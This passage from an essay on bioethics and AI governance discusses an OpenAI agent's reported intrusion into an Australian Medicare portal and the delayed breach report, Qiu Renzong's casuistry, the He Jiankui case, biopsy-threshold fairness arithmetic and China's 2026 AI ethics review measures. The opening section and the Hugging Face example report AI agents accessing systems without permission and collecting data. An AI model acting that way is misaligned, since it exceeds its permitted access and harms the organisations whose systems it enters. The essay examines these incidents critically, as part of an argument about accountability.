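Research ethics also has rules for events that only create a risk, which matters because OpenAI could object that these deadlines do not apply to a breach that injured nobody. American federal guidance gives the example of a thief who steals a researcher's laptop containing unencrypted information about participants' drug use. The researcher has to report the theft to the ethics review committee even if nobody ever reads the files, and the guidance recommends doing so within two weeks. OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the breach to report it, and then wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs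 from the public.

OpenAI's position is worse in one respect, because participants in a trial have agreed to some risk and Services Australia had agreed to none. Qiu takes from Pellegrino and Thomasma the rule that the side with more knowledge must protect the other. From 12 August at the latest, OpenAI knew about the open server and the agency did not.

#### The judgement and the rule

The intrusion was wrong but, on the available evidence, did little direct harm. The delay after 12 August was the more serious fault, because by then OpenAI could have reduced the risk with one email. Albanese came to a similar view, calling the direct implications minor and the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

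The first 54 days show a gap in the rule from clinical trials, which starts the deadline when the company learns of the harm. This works fairly well for drugs, because a patient who falls ill usually tells someone. But the owner of a portal may never notice an agent's visit, and OpenAI found this one only in a review of "billions" of past runs. Such a deadline would give a company little reason to look for harm. A revised rule would also have to set how soon developers must check what their agents have done.

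The proposals in Australia only partly do this. According to the Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), laws expected to start in 2027 may make reporting compulsory, and the government wants penalties for companies that don't report cyber incidents "rapidly". An official review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by one's own AI model, which could cover a failure to check. A separate proposal, reported by iTnews, would force third parties to disclose breaches involving government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. It would probably not have covered this case, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had taken any identifiers.

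### Few cases and old biases

Casuistry depends on settled cases, and AI has few of them. The Medicare example suggests that cases from medicine can fill part of the gap, and AI cases are accumulating. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, drew attention to an OpenAI test in which models accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The people interviewed for iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI noticed only after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. A committee judging the Medicare breach could compare it with this case, another AI intrusion that the developer was slow to notice.

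Adding more cases doesn't solve the harder problem of choosing the right comparison. Zhang says it remains unclear how a judgement about one case can extend by analogy to others and become a general rule. Someone could compare the Medicare breach to a burglary, to an accident in a drug trial, or to the work of a security researcher who finds a weakness and reports it. The last comparison best fits OpenAI's email, which described a "security vulnerability" that its model had identified, and it makes the company look almost helpful. But a responsible security researcher wouldn't use the weakness to collect data and then report it 83 days later. Those differences matter because they concern permission and how long the risk lasted, so the choice of comparison depends partly on the principles.

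Another objection is that settled cases can be wrong. Doctors once thought it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and a casuist at the time could have cited wide agreement. Qiu gives a worse example from his own field, a Chinese textbook of medical ethics that called disabled people "inferior births" and declared that several kinds of people must not have children. Other textbooks copied it. An AI developer who treats past practice as settled could repeat such mistakes on a larger scale, much as the American algorithm in the previous section carried forward unequal spending on Black patients.

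Qiu's remedy is to demand an argument for every conclusion, including the old ones. This is a good answer to the textbook authors, who had copied a verdict without giving any reasons. It works less well when everyone comparing the cases shares the bias and finds the bad argument convincing. People from the affected group would probably notice the problem sooner, which is a reason to have them help compare the cases and not just list them among those affected.

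### Universal principles and Chinese values

Qiu quotes Engels's remark that principles are the result of an inquiry, not its starting point. The cases that shaped bioethics came mostly from Germany and the United States, so if Engels is right, an inquiry into Chinese cases might have led to different principles.

Fan Ruiping (2011), in *導言：中國生命倫理學前途何在？* ("Introduction: what future for Chinese bioethics?"), complains that mainland researchers have imported modern Western values as "universal values" and merely adapted them to local use. Bian Lin (2010) wants a bioethics with its own metaphysics and a basis in Chinese tradition. Chen (2022) argues that universalism neglects culture and makes everyone's ethics the same. Ai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *To solve the dilemma of modern medical ethics review*, extend the complaint to ethics review, which they say rests mainly on Western frameworks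 and fits Chinese settings poorly.

Their most practical disagreement with the four principles is about who decides. Zhang points out that Confucian ethics starts from the family rather than the independent individual, so the principle of respect for autonomy doesn't settle whose autonomy to respect. Zhang Yan and Deng Rui (2024) therefore describe informed consent as a decision the family makes together. If the hospital's screening model flagged a possible cancer, a doctor who took this view might speak to the family first.

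Qiu criticised this movement at the forum, calling it "ridiculous" to reject international norms by stressing China's cultural characteristics. He had just described the Nuremberg principles and outside ethics review, so those are the norms he meant. In the same discussion he proposed that Chinese scholars draft their own standards instead of copying foreign rules wholesale. They would invite foreign experts to criticise the drafts, and arrive at binding rules that take the Chinese situation into account. Qiu (2004) also edited a book on Asian perspectives in bioethics with the subtitle "A Quest for Moral Diversity".

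His attack on the scholarship is often fair. He notes that the word *ren* (仁), usually translated as benevolence, occurs 105 times in the *Analects* with varying meanings, and that many who quote it have no training in reading classical texts. But he also compares "Confucian bioethics" to "Christian bioethics", a term he considers contradictory because religion rests on faith and ethics on reason. This comparison is weak because a claim about what family members owe one another doesn't depend on faith, and people can argue for or against it like any other moral claim.

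Some positions fall in between. Jecker and Chung (2025), in *Confucian-inspired global bioethics*, keep the idea of international guidelines but want them to recognise values that Western authors tend to leave out, such as people's relationship with nature. Zhang describes a proposal by the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom to treat general principles as a first level and Buddhist or Asian bioethics as a second, where people settle concrete problems. Qiu's practice of pairing shared principles with local rules is similar.

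Under Qiu's method, the doctor with the cancer result would first find out what this patient wants. Many patients may prefer to let their families decide, and a universalist can respect that as the patient's choice. The case is harder when the patient wants to know the result and the family wants to hide it. Respect for persons favours telling the patient. If defenders of family decisions would also tell the patient, the two sides agree on what to do but not on why, as the members of the Belmont commission often did. If they would not, the two sides also disagree about what to do, and the patient has the most to lose.

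## Why declared principles and technical fixes are not enough

People can agree on a principle, or even on a particular case, and still not act on it. Much of what Qiu said at the 2020 forum was about this problem. He was talking about emerging technologies in general and drew his evidence from Chinese biomedical research.

### Rules that officials didn't enforce

Qiu's first complaint was that rules lag behind technology. Ethicists had discussed genetics for decades and helped produce regulations, but those regulations had still not caught up with the fastest-moving fields.

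According to Jia, Qiu also said that the health ministry already had detailed rules on ethics review, but that these "were not effectively enforced". Some researchers avoided them because of conflicts of interest. He partly blamed policies that only encourage scientists to make money, and said the government should revoke them.

Qiu recalled that when scientists invited him to help draft the 863 Program, a state plan for high technology, some officials told him it was time to advance science, not to discuss ethics. Other policymakers, he said, saw ethics as an obstacle to science, or thought loose rules would help China overtake countries with strict ones. He concluded that emerging technologies need ethical thinking in advance and separate rules for each technology.

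The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the diagnosis. Introducing rules earlier would deal with the lag, but researchers who ignored the health ministry's rules could ignore these too. The rules would also need to be backed by inspection and penalties, which Qiu and his colleagues had proposed the year before, after a scandal.

### The gene-edited babies

On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. Zhai, Lei and Qiu (2019) report in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* that 122 Chinese scientists condemned him that same day.

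The couples had signed a consent form, but in the Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists Respond to the Case of He Jiankui*, Zhai Xiaomei, Lei Ruipeng, Zhu Wei and Qiu gave three reasons why the couples' consent was invalid. He Jiankui had not told them everything about the study, had asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and had promised each couple 280,000 yuan (about $40,000), which was enough to distort their decision. In the Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, Lei and the sociologist Joy Zhang say that the form resembled a business contract, meant to protect the researchers from legal claims.

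An honest consent form might not have been enough either. Zhai, Lei and Qiu argue that nobody could give the parents the information they needed, because the editing's effects on the children and their descendants were unpredictable.

Accounts of the ethics approval conflict. Jia said at the forum that a Shenzhen hospital's committee had approved the experiment, apparently without understanding genome editing. But local authorities had reported in January 2019 that the approval papers were forged, according to Zhang Zhihao (2019), in *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say*. The authorities' account is probably the better one, since it came from an investigation. Training helps a committee that approves a study out of ignorance, but a forger bypasses the committee, so someone also has to check the papers. Joy Zhang and Lei add that He Jiankui had entered his study in a national database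 and that no authority reviewed the entry.

He Jiankui received a three-year prison sentence. In the Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists* (2020), Lei and Qiu called it "ridiculous" that the case had become one of practising medicine without a licence, and explained that this happened because breaking the rules on gene manipulation wasn't a crime in China. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* lists four sets of Chinese rules that He broke, all departmental documents with little legal force and no adequate penalties.

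The case fits Qiu's account of failed enforcement, including the role of money, since He Jiankui was running eight biotech companies. Qiu didn't think He had acted alone. Interviewed for *Chinese bioethicists call for 'reboot' of biomedical regulation* (Cohen, 2019), Qiu asked for independent investigators and a public report. Later, in a comment under Joy Zhang and Lei's essay, he said they had overlooked "ethics dumping", in which researchers take work abroad that their own country's rules would forbid. Qiu pointed to the involvement of He's American doctoral supervisor. If Qiu is right, the officials who hoped that loose rules would give China an advantage overlooked the fact that such rules also attract other countries' riskiest experiments.

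### The 2019 *Nature* comment

Lei, Zhai, Zhu and Qiu published their proposals in *Nature* in May 2019, under the title "Reboot Ethics Governance in China". Wang, writing for Lei's university, lists six:

1. Government departments should write ethical norms and interim rules for gene editing, stem cells and similar technologies before anyone develops or uses them.
2. A national registry, open to the public, should record each trial's protocol, ethics approval and researchers.
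3. The National Health Commission should monitor all gene-editing centres and fertility clinics, public and private.
4. The national academies should give research institutions up-to-date rules and consent procedures, which would also help researchers to spot violations.
5. Researchers, students and science journalists should receive training in bioethics.
6. The government should act against discrimination towards disabled people.

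The second and third proposals respond most directly to He's methods. With a public registry, hospital staff could have noticed a listed approval that their committee had never given. Wang Xiaodong (2019) reports in *Bioethics experts call for more oversight* that the four also wanted harsher punishments, including disqualification from research. They doubted that scientists would regulate themselves well under market pressure, and they wanted the State Council, China's cabinet, to take over from the separate ministries.

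Scientific American's *China Needs Stronger Ethical Safeguards in Biomedicine* lists seven technologies for which the four wanted codes of conduct, and AI isn't among them. Zhai, Lei and Qiu did include AI in their article that summer, though only for its use in medicine. They expected it to improve diagnosis and help track epidemics. They also warned that data on human behaviour, sorted by race, gender or income, can build racist or sexist assumptions into predictions. A few months before COVID-19 appeared, they cautioned that past behaviour may be a poor guide to an unprecedented event such as an epidemic.

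This joint passage is more specific about AI than anything Qiu said at the forum. The article also explains that rules must come first and be tentative because emerging technologies carry large risks as well as benefits, have uncertain effects, and raise new ethical problems, with AI as the example of such problems. But Qiu and his two co-authors leave AI out when they list the technologies for which Chinese bioethicists plan to draft rules.

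### The AI principles of 2019

Chinese AI researchers and officials were publishing declarations of AI principles at about the same time. The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 contain 15 principles, one of them on informed consent. On 17 June a committee set up by the science ministry published eight national principles, including fairness, privacy and safety. Zeng told the forum that the national document makes harmony a core principle.

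Qiu didn't assess either one, but his argument applies to both. If detailed rules on ethics review failed because officials didn't enforce them, a list of values with no procedure is unlikely to do better. A company could endorse the Beijing principle on informed consent and keep collecting data under a form that covers unknown uses. Nobody would have to inspect the form, and the company would face no penalty under the principles.

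Scientists can share the values in a declaration of principles without always considering ethics in their work. In 2018 the China Association for Science and Technology surveyed 12,332 Chinese scientists, and nearly 90% said that unethical practices do deep harm. Yet fewer than a quarter said they would always consider research ethics when designing an experiment, and only 5% said they knew much about ethics guidelines beyond those on academic honesty.

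Duan Weiwen, not Qiu, said that regulating AI cannot stop at abstract norms, which is closer to a direct criticism of such lists. But Duan said in the same remarks that he fully agreed with thinking ahead about ethics.

Declarations can still be useful as a first step. The Beijing document called for more detailed guidelines for particular uses of AI. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* reports that President Xi Jinping had asked in 2018 for laws and institutional mechanisms as well as ethics, so the government apparently never expected principles alone to be enough.

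### Why engineers can't settle it

Another response is to skip the principles and build fairness into the software. Engineers can do much of this by collecting better data, testing each group separately and adjusting the model. But they can't make every kind of error equal across groups, and deciding which kind to equalise is a moral choice.

Suppose a model flags people for a biopsy. In group C, 20% of people have the disease, and in group D 10% do. The hospital can keep the error rates the same in both groups, or it can set a stricter threshold for group D so that flagged people in both groups are equally likely to have the disease.

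| | Group C | Group D, same error rates | Group D, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who are ill | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Ill people flagged | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 (10%) | 90 (10%) | 30 (3.3%) |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 67% | 47% | 67% |

When the error rates are the same for both groups, more than half of the biopsies in group D are unnecessary, compared with a third in group C. With the stricter threshold, the share of unnecessary biopsies is equal, but the model misses 40% of the ill people in group D, compared with 20% in group C.

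The conflict comes from arithmetic rather than careless programming. If *p* is the proportion of people who are ill, *s* the proportion of ill people flagged and *f* the proportion of healthy people flagged, the share of flagged people who are ill is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When two groups have the same *s* and *f* but a different *p*, that share must differ unless the model never flags a healthy person or never flags an ill one.

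The stricter threshold spares 60 healthy people a biopsy and misses 20 more who are ill. That is a bad exchange if the biopsy is minor and the disease deadly, but it may be a good one if the biopsy is dangerous and the disease grows slowly. An engineer can set the threshold once someone has decided, but no test of the software shows which decision is right.

In *Before Ethical Thoughts*, the philosopher Xu Meng objects to treating bias, opacity and dependence on data as ethical problems from the start. Xu argues that they are inherent technical defects of machine learning, and that critics who judge them morally ask too much of the technology. This is a fair warning against assuming that someone is to blame for every biased result. But if some defects are unavoidable, as Xu says, they will harm some people whatever the engineers do, and someone has to decide which people will bear that harm.

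Qiu doesn't make this argument about error rates or discuss purely technical approaches to AI, either at the forum or in the article with Zhai and Lei. His general distinction between what people can do and what they should do supports the argument, but the application to software is not his.

### Ethics review reaches AI

China has since gone well beyond declarations. In *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an official shift after the He case from reacting to problems to preventing them. The policy's name resembles Qiu's phrase. How much he influenced it is unclear, though he told Cohen that health officials had often accepted bioethicists' suggestions when drafting rules.

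In 2022 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology, which set a direction more than they imposed duties. The science ministry's draft called them "guiding opinions", and the final title is less authoritative, as the translator notes in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. In September 2023 ten government bodies issued trial measures for ethics review across science and technology. Zhou Weijia and colleagues (2024) highlight the measures' list of riskier activities, which outside experts must review a second time.

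The measures for AI came next. MIIT, the industry ministry, produced a draft in 2025 and issued the final measures with nine other bodies on 20 March 2026. They took effect the same day, though they are still labelled "trial". In *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, Zhu Yanran (2026) calls them the country's first regulations dedicated to the subject.

Universities, hospitals and companies whose AI work may carry ethical risks must set up a committee. At least five members must attend a review meeting, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve a project, reject it or ask for changes. Article 15 lists what reviewers must check. The draft had five points and the final version has six, which correspond roughly to the principles of bioethics:

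| What reviewers check | Closest bioethical principle |
|---|---|
| Scientific and social value, and whether the benefits justify the risks | Beneficence |
| Choice of training data, design of the model, and steps against bias | Justice |
| Robustness, the user's ability to intervene, and emergency plans | Non-maleficence |
| Disclosure of the system's purpose, workings and risks | Respect for persons |
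| Logs that make each stage traceable, and staff qualifications | None directly |
| Protection of private data | Respect for persons |

Social value has moved from the last point in the draft to the first, which matches Qiu's reading of the Nuremberg Code. The separate point on privacy is new. Informed consent isn't on the list, which is surprising in a system descended from medical ethics. Committees can still consider it under Article 35, which refers them to the 2023 measures and other laws for anything the AI measures leave out. Reviewers must also ask about bias but aren't told which errors to equalise, so they would have to make the choice in the biopsy example themselves.

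The penalties are weaker than Qiu's argument calls for. Article 32 sets no penalties of its own and refers to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. A company that skips review may therefore be punished only if one of those laws covers what it did. Lei and Qiu had complained of a similar gap after He Jiankui's trial.

Some of the review serves the state as much as the public. Three kinds of AI project need a second review by experts, according to China Electronics News:

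- systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

The first and third would be familiar to a medical ethicist. The second could equally protect people from manipulation or the government from criticism. Article 26 also lets developers of generative AI and recommendation algorithms skip the second review if another regulator already checks their ethics during approval or registration.

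There is little evidence yet of how AI committees perform. In the association's 2018 survey of 324 institutions, 87.5% of medical institutions had an ethics body, compared with 17.6% of universities and 1% of companies. Companies develop much of China's AI, and most of them probably had no existing ethics body to build on. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 to help set up committees and regional service centres. The centres are meant to review projects for organisations without a suitable committee.

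### Weak or captured committees

A committee can approve bad research because its members don't understand it or because their employer wants the project to go ahead. Sun Qiang, the monkey-cloning researcher, told the forum that reviews of animal experiments are easy to pass and that some committees aren't qualified to do them.

Zhai proposed sending medium- and high-risk research to a provincial or ministerial committee. Zhai, Lei and Qiu had gone further in 2019, proposing that every project involving an emerging biotechnology need institutional, provincial and national approval. Either plan should help with ignorance, since a national committee can recruit better experts than a local hospital. It would help less with capture, because a higher committee belongs to a government that wants China to lead in AI, and Qiu himself complained that some policymakers saw ethics as a hindrance.

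Unlike the draft, the AI measures bar a service centre from carrying out both the first and the second review of the same project, which is a useful safeguard. But each company still funds its own committee, and the measures don't require committees to publish their decisions. Qiu told Cohen that investigations of misconduct should be independent and public. Applying the same standard to committees would make it easier for outsiders to notice one that never rejects a project.

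### Rules made before anyone knows the effects

Anticipating ethical problems is also difficult for a reason David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change by the time people know them. A rule made too early may forbid something useful. Joy Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that China lost its lead in one area of research because of a hasty ban.

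Zhai, Lei and Qiu accept the uncertainty and reply that the first rules must be tentative and revised as knowledge grows. They also distinguish caution from prohibition. With Zhu, they proposed a moratorium on gene editing for human reproduction but defended the long-term goal of preventing inherited disease, and warned against discarding the good along with the bad.

This reply suits a technology that stays in the laboratory while people learn about it. But AI was already in wide use when Qiu spoke in 2020, so rules can only be made in advance for new models and new uses. The AI measures allow for some revision, with follow-up reviews at least once a year in most cases and every six months for the riskiest projects. Between reviews, developers must report changes in risk.

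Revision also depends on people looking for problems. The 2025 draft required applicants to assess the risks of a system's "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final version mentions only the intended use.
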